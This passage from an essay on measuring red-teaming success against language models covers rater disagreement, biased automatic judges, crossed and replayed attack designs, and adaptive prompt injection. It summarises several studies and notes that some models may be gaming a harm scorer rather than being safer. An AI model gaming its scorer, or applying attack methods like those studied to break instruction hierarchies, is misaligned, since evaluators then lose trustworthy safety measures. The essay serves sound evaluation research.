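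When attackers rate their own attempts, their skill (a) can't be separated from their rating standard (r). A person who reports 60% success may be good at attacking or may count half-hearted replies as successes. If each person attacks both systems and applies the same standard to both, these effects largely cancel out when the systems are compared. But to learn the true success rate or which attackers are skilled, the evaluator needs someone else to rate the attempts.

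### 38,961 attempts by 324 people

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for this kind of evaluation. Researchers at Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers to attack 12 models of four types, each in three sizes. One type had almost no safety measures, one had examples of good behavior in its prompt, one showed only the least harmful of 16 draft replies, and one was trained using human feedback. The crowdworkers talked to randomly assigned models without knowing which they had, and rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation.

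About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, averaging some 620 each, compared with 28 each for everyone else. Differences in skill therefore add at least as much uncertainty to the overall success rate as they would with 77 equally active attackers. Some people also reused one formula many times to finish more tasks, so their hundreds of attempts tested the models less thoroughly than the same number of different attacks would have.

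The attempts were also uneven across models. The largest prompted model received 17,739, and no other received more than 3,081. Ganguli and colleagues used the extra data to train an automatic harmfulness scorer, which they then used to build the two safer types. At least some attempts on the prompted model must have come before those types existed, so people who attacked the later models may have had more practice. Random assignment couldn't have prevented this. But practice would have made the later models look less safe, so it can't explain why the type that filtered its drafts was the hardest to attack.

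A mixed model showed that some attackers were much more effective than others. Ganguli and colleagues then reanalyzed the results with a separate intercept for each attacker, adjusting for how harmful the attacker's stated plan was and for the recruitment platform, and the main results held. This is good evidence against the kind of error in the example above, because the intercepts account for attackers' general skill. But the analysis had no attacker-by-system term, so it probably overstates how precisely the results apply to other attackers.

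The study also found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, according to the automatic scores, but attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The scorer was trained on attackers' choices between pairs of replies, and the researchers had trained these models to maximize its scores. The larger models may therefore have been safer, or just better at getting high scores.

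### Disagreement about what counts as success

For 1,000 of the attempts, three other people also rated the attacker's success. Agreement among the four raters, measured by Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.32 on the full scale. Kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as no closer than a 0 and a 4, which is one reason agreement rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. It rose to 0.55 when they also excluded the attacker's own rating. Attackers apparently judged their attempts somewhat differently from outsiders, but kappa can't show whether attackers claimed too many successes or outsiders missed some. In some attempts, attackers sought specialist information, and the researchers didn't know whether the raters could tell if the replies were accurate enough to be dangerous.

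*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, used different people to attack the model and to rate the conversations. 225 attackers held 8,360 conversations with one model, and in each they tried to make it break a particular rule. Two other people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Using separate raters roughly doubled the labor, since participants spent 1,614 hours attacking and 1,622 hours rating.

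For attacks that targeted a demographic group, the researchers mostly chose raters from that group, and they collected ratings from outsiders for comparison. They also had members of the group make about half of these attacks.

| Outcome | Members of the group | Outsiders | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters: hate speech rule broken | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Raters: stereotype rule broken | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
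| Attackers: broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attackers: broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

Matching raters to the targeted group therefore made a clear difference only for hate speech, and matching attackers made no significant difference. The p-value overstates the certainty of the hate speech result, because the test treats the ratings as independent even though each rater judged about 58 conversations on average. Weidinger and colleagues also report a combined figure for outsiders, given as 30% in the text and 39% in a table. Neither is consistent with the separate rates, which are both 41%.

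Agreement was again moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 for yes or no. Raters disagreed about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule. Some also blamed the attacker instead of the model when the attacker forced or tricked it into a harmful reply. Those raters may count fewer successes for a forceful attacker than for a subtle one who gets the same output.

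Matching attackers to the targeted group can also be hard on the attackers. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups made 82 attempts and found the work mentally demanding and emotionally taxing. Of those attempts, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts count as failures, 76% if they are dropped and 80% if they count as successes.

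Undecided cases also occur in larger studies. In a pilot evaluation by the US standards agency, NIST (2025), annotators judging whether an application had violated its rules answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. These figures include ordinary use as well as red teaming. An evaluator should decide how to count undecided cases before seeing which system has more of them.

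### When the judge errs more on one system

Many studies avoid human disagreement by using automatic judges. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only 13 used human annotation. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The researchers then applied eight automatic evaluators from this literature to the same outputs. For one attack method, they also had a human label all 1,040 replies from two Llama models:

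| Who or what judged success | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama-3 look more robust and the moderation tool made it look less robust, but only the second difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. Both differences seem to come largely from the evaluators' errors. The classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 replies that the human had labeled as successes, mostly misinformation. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the human had not, and 32 of those were apparently refusals. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. When a language model rated harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did.

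All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 that the human had labeled as successes. One person supplied all the human labels, so they are a reference point and can't be used to measure how much people would disagree. Comparisons with large differences were more reliable, since every evaluator found a second attack method more successful than the first, by 58 to 91 percentage points.

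Chouldechova and colleagues explain how errors of this kind distort a comparison. Let α be the true success rate, and let H and F be the judge's hit and false-alarm rates, as in lie detection but with successful attacks in place of lies. The expected observed rate is

Hα + F(1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. But the observed rates are 46% and 60%, because H is 76% and F is 16% for the first system, while H is 90% and F is 30% for the second. In the additive model's terms, this is a rater-by-system interaction, which the simple formula for red teaming leaves out. A human rater can also cause it, for example by reading one system's polite refusals more carefully than another's.

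If H and F are the same for both systems, the judge will shrink a real gap between them but can't create one. With H at 90% and F at 30%, a true difference of 20 points appears as 12. To correct the rates, an evaluator can have experts check a sample of successes and failures from each system, use the results to estimate H and F, and calculate (observed rate − F)/(H − F). In the example, this gives 50% for both systems. The method requires a clear definition of success, since experts who disagree about what is harmful will produce different corrections.

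### Attackers who meet several systems

Attackers may try a method that worked on one system on the next, so a fully crossed design can favor whichever system comes first. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, limited this problem with partial crossing. In the study, 127 people tried to make models break higher-priority instructions, such as a rule against revealing a password. Each attacker received ten combinations of a system and a type of task, and never the same type twice. A program decided whether each attempt had succeeded, which removed rater differences.

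| System | Tasks attempted | Tasks completed | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 36.2% | 33 |
| GPT-5-Mini with extra training | 265 | 11.7% | 52 |
| The same, with an output monitor | 268 | 7.1% | 43 |

The first improvement is about seven standard errors if the tasks are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The further drop with the monitor is less certain, at 1.8 standard errors. The results cover 804 tasks, although ten for each of 127 people would make 1,270. The remaining tasks are spread almost evenly over the systems, which makes a large imbalance in attackers less likely but doesn't rule it out.

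Payment also affected how hard people tried. Everyone who succeeded on a combination split a bounty, usually $510 when 17 people attacked it. At the observed rates, about six people would succeed against the original model and get $85 each, while a single winner against the monitored version would get the full $510. Splitting the bounty discouraged attackers from sharing their methods, but it also gave them more reason to persist against systems that seemed difficult. If they did persist more, the success rates understate how much safer the trained versions were. A fixed time limit for each task would make effort more equal, but it would reveal less about what a determined attacker can do.

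### Replaying fixed attempts

An evaluator can also record attempts once and replay them on every system. The attempts then work like shared items, so the attackers' general skill cancels out of the comparison, and no attacker can be more tired or practiced with one system than with another. Replay also lets evaluators reuse expensive work. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven experts spent 144 hours on attacks, at a cost of about $20,000. The study pooled their attacks with those found by two automated methods and replayed them on six models, using the same 45 cases for each.

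Replaying attempts on two systems is fair only if the choice of attempts doesn't favor one of them. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts, of which 30 work on A and 30 work on B, including 10 that work on both. If the evaluator replays only the 30 that worked on A, the attacks succeed 100% of the time on A and 33% of the time on B, although the two systems are equally vulnerable to the full set. Evaluators can avoid this bias by developing equal numbers of attempts against each system and keeping the failed ones.

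A more serious loss is that recorded attackers can't respond to what the system does. In a conversation, a person's third message depends on the first two replies, and a new system may reply differently. Even automated attackers can succeed much more often when they adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attempts with adaptive ones, which change in response to the system. On one small open model, the highest success rate averaged 21.7% with fixed attempts and 41.8% with adaptive ones. That gap of 20.1 points shrank to 11.5 on another model, so an evaluator can't correct replayed scores by adding a constant, and replay may not identify which system is safer against adaptive attackers.

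Fixed attempts also lose their value as developers learn to block them. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the trained model resisted every attack in one fixed internal test, up from 44% before training, yet human attackers who could adapt still completed 11.7% of their tasks. The figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks were different. Still, a test that every new model passes can no longer rank them. Replay is therefore most useful for checking whether an update has reopened a known weakness. To show how well a system withstands human attackers, the evaluator needs people who can adapt, preferably with each person attacking several systems. Replaying their attempts on all the systems afterwards takes little extra work and shows which weaknesses the systems share.

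### Which attackers the rate describes

As in persuasion experiments, the average depends on the mix of people. In the first example, if skilled attackers made only 1% of real attempts, the success rate in use would be 20.4%. That average is little help to a developer who fears a single skilled attacker, who would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

Instructions can change how often the same attackers succeed. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied widely. The researchers then gave an AI attacker 45 versions of the instructions and ran 22,500 attempts on five models. The attacker succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they defined harm explicitly. But all 45 versions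 came from five original texts, so other differences between those texts could explain both results. Human attackers may also respond differently. Using the same instructions for every system at least prevents differences in wording from favoring one system.

Some red teaming looks for harmful behavior that no one had anticipated, rather than estimating a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof" and distinguish it from measurement. The evaluator should therefore want the most skilled and varied attackers available and has no reason to adjust for their skill. One confirmed success shows that the system can fail, whoever found it. A lack of successes is harder to interpret, because the system may be safe or the attackers may not have been good enough.
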